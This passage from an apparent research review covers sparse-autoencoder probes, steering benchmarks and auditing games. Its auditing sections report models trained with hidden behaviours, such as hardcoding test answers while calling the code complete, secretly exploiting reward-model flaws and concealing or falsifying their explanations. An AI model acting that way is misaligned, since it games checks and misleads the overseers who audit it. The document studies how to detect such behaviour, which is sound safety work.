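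The SAE probe did worse on the same unseen datasets, with 0.838. On Gemma-3-27B, however, it was more accurate than the dense probe, at 76.2% against 68.3%. This difference may come more from the thresholds the probes used to separate malicious prompts from benign ones than from what they detected. Fomin reports an AUROC of 0.920 on unseen datasets for Gemma, slightly higher than for Llama, so the dense probe probably ranked the prompts well but used a poor threshold. Using an SAE also didn't reliably prevent the probe from relying on accidental patterns. Of the 50 latents with the most weight, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma lost at least half of their weight, or changed sign, when Fomin removed some dataset from training.

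*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same weakness. A threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and dense probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A monitoring team would need to recalibrate such a probe on its own traffic, whether or not the probe uses an SAE.

SAEs seem to help when nobody has labelled examples of what to look for. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains detectors only on safe text to flag anything unusual. Giving one such detector SAE latents instead of raw activations raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. A dense probe can't be trained this way because it needs examples of both classes. SAEs can also make a detector easier to inspect. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a small set of latents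 as a rule for spotting toxic text in several languages. It trains no classifier on top of the latents, but it still needs labelled text to choose them.

### Discovering concepts nobody specified

Both 2025 studies found SAEs useful for noticing problems in data. At DeepMind, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. The dense probe also benefited from these fixes, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed.

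Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to mark ungrammatical sentences in a standard grammar dataset, including many labelled as correct. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. In another dataset, AI-written text usually ended in a full stop, while human text usually ended in a space.

Dense probes also revealed both problems. For the second, Kantamneni and Engels ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most to punctuation. They still found SAEs much easier to use for this, because the latents already had descriptions. They also suspect that dense probes would miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third strongest.

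These cases suggest using SAEs to find concepts that the researcher hasn't named in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results all come from tasks where the researcher has already named the concept, such as detection and steering. SAEs should do better when the concept is the answer, as in "what makes people click on a headline?", because they supply thousands of candidates to check. A dense probe can't answer that question because it needs a label for every concept it looks for.

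Errors also matter less in discovery. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers, the researcher can label which headlines are about protests and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A latent that misses half of the protest headlines would be a bad detector, but it may still lead to the right hypothesis.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun, Smith, Nanda and colleagues ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of an SAE's latents were active in each. To check the method, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the planted combinations by searching for latents that occurred together but had unrelated descriptions. A language model that read the same texts found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order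 of the texts. The SAE was also 2–8 times cheaper than a language model for finding differences between datasets. Using it, they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

This is evidence that SAEs can help people analyse text, a narrower claim than that they reveal how a model works. The texts can come from any source, and the model with the SAE only reads them.

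Methods for discovering concepts also need strong baselines. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave a language model a searchable store of 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, each with its surrounding text, and simple tools for averaging and subtracting them. Given a passage's average activation, this agent looked up similar activations, named what their texts had in common, removed the corresponding direction and searched again. The concepts it listed covered about 1.9 times as much of the passage's content as those from a public SAE.

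The comparison may disadvantage the SAE, which was trained on single tokens rather than averages over a passage. On legislative summaries, the agent did well only after the researchers added legal documents to the store, though they see being able to add documents as an advantage over retraining an SAE. Listing the main topics of a passage is also easier than finding something unexpected.

They also tested detection on ten concepts taken from the written descriptions of SAE latents. They used each latent to detect the concept in its own description, and the average AUROC was 0.704. Directions that the agent built from 25 example sentences per concept scored 0.892. A researcher can therefore learn what to look for from a latent's description even when the latent itself is mediocre at detecting it. That fits the distinction Peng and colleagues draw, but it leaves open whether an SAE is the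 best source of ideas about what to look for. Running the retrieval agent on Jiang's planted combinations would test that more directly than asking it for a passage's main topics.

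## Changing behaviour: legible features and steering

Steering changes a model's activations to change what it writes, whereas concept detection only reads them. If a latent is active on text about weddings, a researcher might hope that turning it up will make the model write about weddings. Legible latents seem well suited to steering because the researcher can use the same description to choose a latent and to predict the effect of turning it up.

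To steer with a latent, the researcher adds its decoder direction to the activation at one layer while the model writes:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, m\, v$$

Here $v$ is the direction, scaled to length one, $m$ is usually the latent's highest recorded activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor. If $m$ is 40 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, every activation vector moves 20 units along $v$. A small shift may have no visible effect, while a large one can make the model ignore the user's request or repeat a single word.

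### The AxBench score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark around this trade-off. A language model acting as judge rates each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the user's instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The response's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any of them is 0:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

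In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) turned up a latent for alcohol in Gemma-2-9B and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. When they turned up a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for instruction, so its overall score was 0.

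A response with no zero ratings scores at least 1. An average far below 1 therefore means that most responses scored 0.

### SAEs against prompting and simple baselines

Wu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. For each layer they took 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that should represent it. They steered responses to ten instructions per concept, using five to choose the steering factor and the other five for the final score. They also measured how well most of the methods detected the same concepts in text.

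| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

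An average of 0.165 means that at most one response in six scored above 0. Prompting, where a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, scored more than five times as high. Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison somewhat unfair, since the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. But the SAE also scored lower than the difference of means, a method that needed only 144 examples per concept and subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

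Detection was a poor guide to steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but the worst steering method in the table. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. The direction that best separates texts may be one that the later layers hardly use.

Wu and colleagues blamed the SAE result partly on the automatic descriptions, which tended to be about single tokens rather than broader ideas.

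### Ninety SAEs compared

If poor descriptions were the main problem, SAEs with more legible latents should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this with 90 SAEs in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026). They trained five designs (BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK) at six sparsity levels (L0 from about 50 to 820) on each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). For each SAE, they averaged the automatic explanation scores of 100 random latents, then steered with those latents and averaged the AxBench scores.

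They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which, ignoring ties, is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more legible of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It fell to 0.35 at an L0 of 80 and 0.18 at both 160 and 320, and was negative at 520 (−0.22) and 820 (−0.05). When the SAEs were grouped by design instead, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of the five designs and −0.20 for Gated. These groups are small, with 15 or 18 SAEs each. Each group also mixes SAEs from all three models, so some of the 0.54 could come from differences between the models.

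Sparsity may explain much of the overall correlation between legibility and steering. Within groups of SAEs with the same L0, the correlation averaged only 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. Wang and colleagues also found that SAEs with higher explained variance were less legible (a correlation of −0.41) and slightly worse at steering (−0.20). Explained variance normally rises with L0, so we would expect this pattern if sparser SAEs were both more legible and better at steering. Legibility and steering would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

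Steering with only the most legible latents in each SAE did not help much either. When Wang and colleagues used only the top 10% by explanation score, the steering score fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen.

They give examples of latents whose explanation and steering scores differ in each direction. One latent, described as detecting the symbol pi in mathematics, had a perfect explanation score but a steering score of 0. When they turned it up after the words "I heard that", the model wrote about people who live with their own thoughts. Another latent, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", had an explanation score of only 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32. Steering with it produced a sentence about The Body Shop opening a new branch.

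The second example may reveal more about the description than about the latent. Almost any English text has words for actions or processes, so the judge would probably find this concept in unsteered text too. When a description is vague, it is hard to predict where the latent is active but easy for the judge to find the concept, which lowers the correlation for reasons unrelated to the language model. Scoring unsteered text against the same descriptions would show how large this effect is.

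### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain that a legible latent can fail to steer because what it responds to can differ from what it makes the model write. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 promoted the word "hair", and at a moderate steering factor the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

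They measure the second kind of behaviour with an output score. First they multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. Then they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the latent up by a factor of 10. Among the 20 tokens, they find the one that now ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

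$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

and subtract the value of $P$ without steering. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is close to 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the token gains. The "hair" latent scored 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to be active on the tokens in their own list but had almost no effect on the output. In the last third, latents tended to affect the output but were rarely active on the tokens in their list. Few latents did both. A description written from the texts that activate a latent covers only when the latent is active, not its effect on the output.

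They then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, original AxBench result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

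Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement from selecting latents, but they compare their selected latents with the original result. Compared with their own repeat, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, the repeat scored nearly three times the original result without any selection. They suggest that the repeat scored higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Either could also have raised the scores for LoRA and prompting, which they did not rerun.

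Selection also makes the task easier, because the average then covers only concepts whose latents passed the filter. AxBench measures how well a method can steer towards a given concept, and selection doesn't help a user who needs one of the excluded concepts.

### Selecting by change in token confidence

Wang and colleagues use a rule that ignores meaning altogether. They give the model a neutral prompt and record $p$, the probability of its most likely next token. Then they turn up one latent by a factor of 10 and record the new highest probability, $p'$. The change in token confidence is

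$$\Delta C = -\ln p' - (-\ln p) = \ln \frac{p}{p'}.$$

If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$. A large change in either direction means the latent strongly affects the prediction, whichever token becomes more likely. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several groups of latents with the largest changes, steered with each group, and kept the group that performed best.

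This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Selecting by output score gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255. The paper reports a 52.5% improvement over the output score, but this is the difference between two percentage gains over the unselected SAEs. Relative to the output score's results, the improvement averages about 30%. That is probably still too high, because reporting the score of the best of several groups favours groups that were lucky.

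After selection, the correlation between legibility and steering dropped to 0.08, which is not clearly different from zero. At an L0 of 50 it dropped from 0.54 to 0.25. TopK was an exception, at 0.47. Wang and colleagues conclude that for the latents that steer best, legibility is at best irrelevant and may be harmful.

That conclusion goes further than this correlation supports. The legibility score is still an average over 100 random latents from the SAE, not over the few selected ones. Steering scores from small selected groups are also noisy, and noise pushes any correlation towards zero. The data on individual latents supports the conclusion better. The top quarter of latents for steering covered almost the full range of explanation scores, although on Qwen the very best ones tended to be legible.

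### What remains for legibility to do

Testing what latents do to the output is a better way to rank them for steering than judging their legibility, but it can't completely replace descriptions. Token confidence can identify a latent that changes the output a lot without revealing how it changes it. Someone who wants the model to mention weddings still has to know which latent to turn up. The output score is partly a test of effect and partly a description, because its list of 20 tokens describes a latent by what it makes the model write.

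Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that better descriptions can help more in choosing latents for steering. They labelled latents with the tags that users put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A latent that was often active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others got that label. They kept the 50 best matches per forum. On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums had steering scores close to LoRA's published score, though prompting still scored higher. The selection also used the output score, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Matching a latent's activity to a human label was therefore often enough to predict its effect.

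This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents with labelled data did not improve steering. The results probably differ because AxBench fixed the concept and looked for the best latent, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best pairs of latent and label, so they could skip concepts that the SAE represents badly. Their labels were also simpler. Prompting scored higher on these labels than on the AxBench concepts, and LoRA might have too. The method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

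Jørgensen and Hansen also found that very sparse SAEs had no great advantage for steering. They present this as contradicting Wang and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible. Legibility could be a better predictor of steering performance among sparse SAEs even if dense ones work just as well for steering.

A correctly labelled latent may represent only part of a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents whose activity correlates most with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it. Latents with directions close to a probe's direction were often about equally effective, which suggests that the SAE had split the concept among them and that a researcher should increase several at once.

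### The judge is a proxy too

All the AxBench scores depend on ratings from a language model judge, and Jørgensen and Hansen found clear mistakes in them. With a latent for training turned up, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for concept. With a latent for Spain turned up, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish and also got 0. In a small trial, some of the Danish students' ratings were more generous than the judge's, but the trial showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method.

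Random errors would weaken the correlation between legibility and steering, but shared errors could inflate it. In Wang and colleagues' study, the explanation score and the concept rating both depend on the latent's written description, so a wrong description lowers both scores and pushes the correlation up. Vague descriptions push it down, and the correlation of 0.298 includes an unknown amount of each effect.

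Arad and colleagues also used a measure that needs no judge, counting how many of a latent's 20 promoted tokens appeared in each short steered text. Keeping only latents with an output score above 0.9 raised the average count from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding latents at random made no significant difference. This evidence is not fully independent, because the output score uses the same 20 tokens.

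### SAE latents as a reward for a robot

Latents that track success could also serve as a reward, which puts more pressure on them than steering does. A robot usually gets little feedback until an attempt succeeds or fails, so a signal of progress from inside its control model would be valuable. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study, tested this with Octo-Base, a robot control model, in the SimplerEnv simulator. Some SAE latents followed the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success.

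The researchers turned these latents into a reward without training the model any further. At each stage they generated several candidate sequences of movements and carried out the one with the highest reward. The reward could clearly be optimised, since the chosen sequences scored much higher on it than random ones. Success did not follow:

| Control method | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Octo-Base, unmodified | 4 of 4 |
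| The researchers' own sampler, without reranking | 3 of 4 |
| Highest reward from the chosen SAE latents | 1 of 4 |
| Highest reward from random latents | 1 of 4 |
| Random candidate | 1 of 4 |

With only four episodes, a gap at least as large as 3 against 1 in the sampler's favour would appear about 24% of the time even if the sampler and the SAE reward were equally good. The unmodified model succeeded in all four episodes, so no method could have improved on it. Random choices did just as badly as the SAE reward, so the reranking procedure itself may have disrupted the robot's movements, whatever the reward was. The result is evidence that the reward was no better than chance at picking movements, but only weak evidence that pursuing it caused the failures.

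The forum post *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl* reports a more positive result from a small experiment with a language model, in which training with a reward based on SAE latents raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 7 percentage points. The latents came from the same kind of problems. Accuracy on MATH-500, a different set of mathematics problems, stayed near its starting level, at 18.2%.

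## Finding hidden behaviour: interpretability tools in auditing tests

Detection and steering both start with a named concept, but a safety team checking a new model may not know what to look for. Auditing games imitate this problem. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and an investigator tries to find it without knowing what it is. The first group knows the answer, so it can mark the investigator's report.

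Researchers judge a tool in these games by its uplift, which is how much better the same investigator does with the tool than without it. If an investigator finds the behaviour in 40% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 50% when also using an SAE, the SAE's uplift is 10 percentage points. The comparison matters because investigators can find many planted behaviours through ordinary conversation.

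In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams of people a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. People can take such a test only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Newer tests use AI agents as investigators, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like.

### Thirteen toolkits on 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One version of the model always flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another hardcodes the answers to test cases when a programming problem is impossible, then presents the code as a complete solution. There are four models for each behaviour, because the researchers varied two steps of training:

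- To plant the behaviour, they trained the model either on chat transcripts that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.
- To stop the model from confessing, they either trained it to imitate answers with the confession edited out (supervised fine-tuning), or used a method called KTO, which also trains it away from the original confessions.

Before the training against confessions, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, while models trained on transcripts confessed on about 9%. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

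The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. By default it could only chat with the model being tested and set that model's system prompt. In twelve other configurations it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them captured the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 attempts per model in each of the 13 configurations, or 896 attempts per configuration.

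The best tools were black-box ones, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. Prefilling sets the first words of the model's reply. The agent gained nothing from these tools until the researchers added scaffolding, a second language model that wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results.

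| What the agent had besides chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion leads because of its results on models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of attempts after supervised training against confessions and 82.6% after KTO. The four kinds of model count equally in the total, so its average on models trained on transcripts must have been only about 31%. A model that learned its behaviour from documents probably writes similar documents when it continues raw text. If so, the tool would be little help with a model that acquired the behaviour some other way.

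Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools. An SAE listed the latents active on 50 general prompts. The logit lens turned activations from a middle layer directly into scores for tokens. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation it receives as input, described the activations in words. The other two steered the model, either towards honesty or towards the state it is in when a prefilled reply begins a confession. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

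| Training data for the behaviour | Training against confessions | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | 6.7 points better |
| Transcripts | Supervised | Within 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Honesty steering lowers these averages. In the top row it scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%, against 40.2% for chat. That gain is useful, but it was limited to the easiest targets, and scaffolded text completion was far ahead there too. On the hardest targets, which were trained on transcripts and then with KTO, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

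SAEs helped little on any of the four kinds of model, but they made a clear difference for one model, which was trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With the SAE, it saw latents for AI governance and regulation, asked about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16. The activation oracle led to 14 successes, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools led to 15 each.

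### Why good evidence may not lead to the answer

Some tools produced relevant evidence and still did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

Agents often failed to use a tool that worked. They never called unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. When they used prefilling, they tended to start the model's reply with words the model would probably have produced anyway.

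Tools could also distract the agent. One configuration gave it summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditor, had held with the target model. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas. They did better at finding a model that defers to users even when the users are wrong (41 of 64 attempts, against 17 with chat alone), but worse at finding one that withholds information to protect animals (37 against 60). Honesty steering did more harm, because steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent searched for them.

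Agents could fail to form the right hypothesis even when they had good evidence and paid attention to it. For the model that hardcodes test cases, the SAE showed a latent described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is very close to the planted behaviour. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and did not check whether the model was hardcoding its answers.

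### The cheap tests used to develop the tools

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using two static tests, which need no agent, because running the full agent for every design decision would have cost too much. In one test, a language model reads a batch of the tool's outputs in a single prompt and makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In the other, a language model is told the behaviour and judges whether each output is strong evidence for it. The tool passes this second test if at least 10% of its outputs are judged to be strong evidence.

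Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The strong-evidence test is the less strict of the two, because recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer. The programming latent would probably pass that test, though the latent did not help the agents.

With honesty steering, the agent did 13 points worse than with chat alone, even though the researchers had chosen the steering strength by balancing coherence against the share of steered responses that counted as strong evidence. The static test doesn't score an output that points to the wrong behaviour any lower than one that contains nothing useful, but an agent can waste much of its effort following the misleading output.

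The researchers also tuned their tools on only 12 models, all of which had supervised training to not confess. Some of the drop on KTO models may therefore come from this tuning rather than from a limit of the tools.

### When the model can simply explain itself

A tool that reads a model's internals can get credit for information that auditors could have got by asking the model the right question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. Its benchmark controls how truthfully a model explains itself, to measure what a tool adds in each case.

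They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input has ten labelled fields, and the rule depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might say yes only when logging is off. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after their answer ("yes, because logging is off"), a third learned to give a false one based on unrelated fields ("yes, because tool access is enabled"), and a third learned no explanation.

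An agent sees ten inputs with the model's answers and has to predict its answers to 90 more. Suppose that $D$ is those ten examples, $V$ is the model's explanation, $W$ is the output of a tool, and $Y$ is the model's answer to a new input $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that the best achievable gain in accuracy from the tool satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

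where $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the answer, once the agent has everything else. If the model's explanation states the whole rule, $I$ is zero, and even a perfect tool has no uplift. The converse does not hold, because an agent may fail to use the information it has. A 5-point gain requires $I$ to be only 0.005, compared with $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for a yes-or-no answer that is completely unknown, so a tool could in principle help a good deal while adding very little information.

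The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. "Gradient" measures how strongly the gap between yes and no responds to small changes in each field, and RelP refines the same idea. Circuit tracing tracks how sparse latents influence one another and the output.

| What the agent had besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
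| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model was honest, asking it worked best. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points, and SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so the plain gradient's result is less certain than RelP's. RelP's advantage grew to about 10 points when the agent had only three examples.

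Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools' scores depended on. For most of the tools, the scores reflected what the input contained rather than what the model did with it. RelP was an exception. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in its scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, this accounted for only 2% of the variation, while the field's identity accounted for 47%. The SAE scores separated fields in the rule from other fields no better than chance.

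SAEs were at a particular disadvantage here because they came from Gemma Scope and were trained before anyone planted these rules. There was no reason to expect them to contain a latent for a rule. AuditBench's SAEs also came from the original Llama. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that agents in an earlier auditing game succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, and failed with one whose training data left out the documents that planted the behaviour. An auditor who trains an SAE on the finished model and its data might do better than these benchmarks suggest, but would be relying partly on having the data that planted the behaviour.

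Pando's models are small, the fields have clear labels, and the agent can't choose its own questions. Zhong and colleagues argue that real audits will be harder, so failure in such a favourable setting is a bad sign. They also had Claude Code work on improving the agent for about 25 hours. It tried 78 variants and gained 1 to 2 points over RelP, but found no new kind of signal.

### Why planted behaviours can be easier to read

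Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, and this leaves traces that ordinary training may not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they added this average difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking cakes.

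Given this information and five exchanges with each of 33 models, an agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. With no exchanges, it identified the subject for 82% from the traces alone. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the direction, all three models they tested got worse on the fine-tuning data, and two got better on ordinary text. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace.

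Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters when the visible behaviour stays the same. (A model with a planted behaviour is usually called a "model organism".) They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then asked an activation oracle about each model's activations on unrelated prompts. The oracle revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time, averaged over their training methods. The rate was 10.8% when they worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. It averaged 16.3% when a new model learned the quirk by imitating another model that had it.

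These figures come from comparing each model with an earlier version without the quirk. The oracle did worse without that comparison, and the developer of a new frontier model may have no suitable earlier version for comparison.

The two studies disagree about whether mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data is an easy remedy. Minder and colleagues found that it removed most of the trace, and they recommend it. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy as before in four. The results may differ partly because mixing also weakened the planted beliefs in Minder's models, especially in one Llama model, whereas Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk roughly constant. But their models had only about a billion parameters, and none of the quirks was dangerous.

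### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test tools on natural behaviours and still know the right answers. Its pipeline, CHIVE, looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses to mostly real user prompts, then edits the prompts to find its cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a piece of code. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range of numbers a function could return. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

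Each such experiment becomes a test question. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and a description of the edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. This resembles the prediction tasks in user studies, with an AI agent in place of a person.

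The predictor could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, SAEs and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA is like an SAE that uses a passage of text instead of latents. One language model describes an activation in words, another reconstructs the activation from that description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction.

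The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 questions about Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors. None of the tools helped any of the predictors.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

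The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and it held when the researchers changed the number of tool calls or had another model optimise the prompts overnight.

The tools did affect Opus's answers. With the NLA, it became more inclined to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had none, and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect. Across all the questions, accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

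One example shows how a tool could mislead Opus. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that the name came from Gemma rather than the prompt and that changing the default would not matter. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

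Karvonen and colleagues contrast these results with auditing games, where the same kinds of tools had helped. In one such game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits known flaws in the reward model that scores its answers. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without seeing the model's training data, because the NLA's descriptions of such answers mentioned known biases of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help.

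A planted behaviour of this kind looks out of place, because a request for a recipe has nothing to do with reward models. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the predictor already has. The predictor still needs information on whether that part of the prompt produced the behaviour, but the NLA's descriptions included this causal link for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

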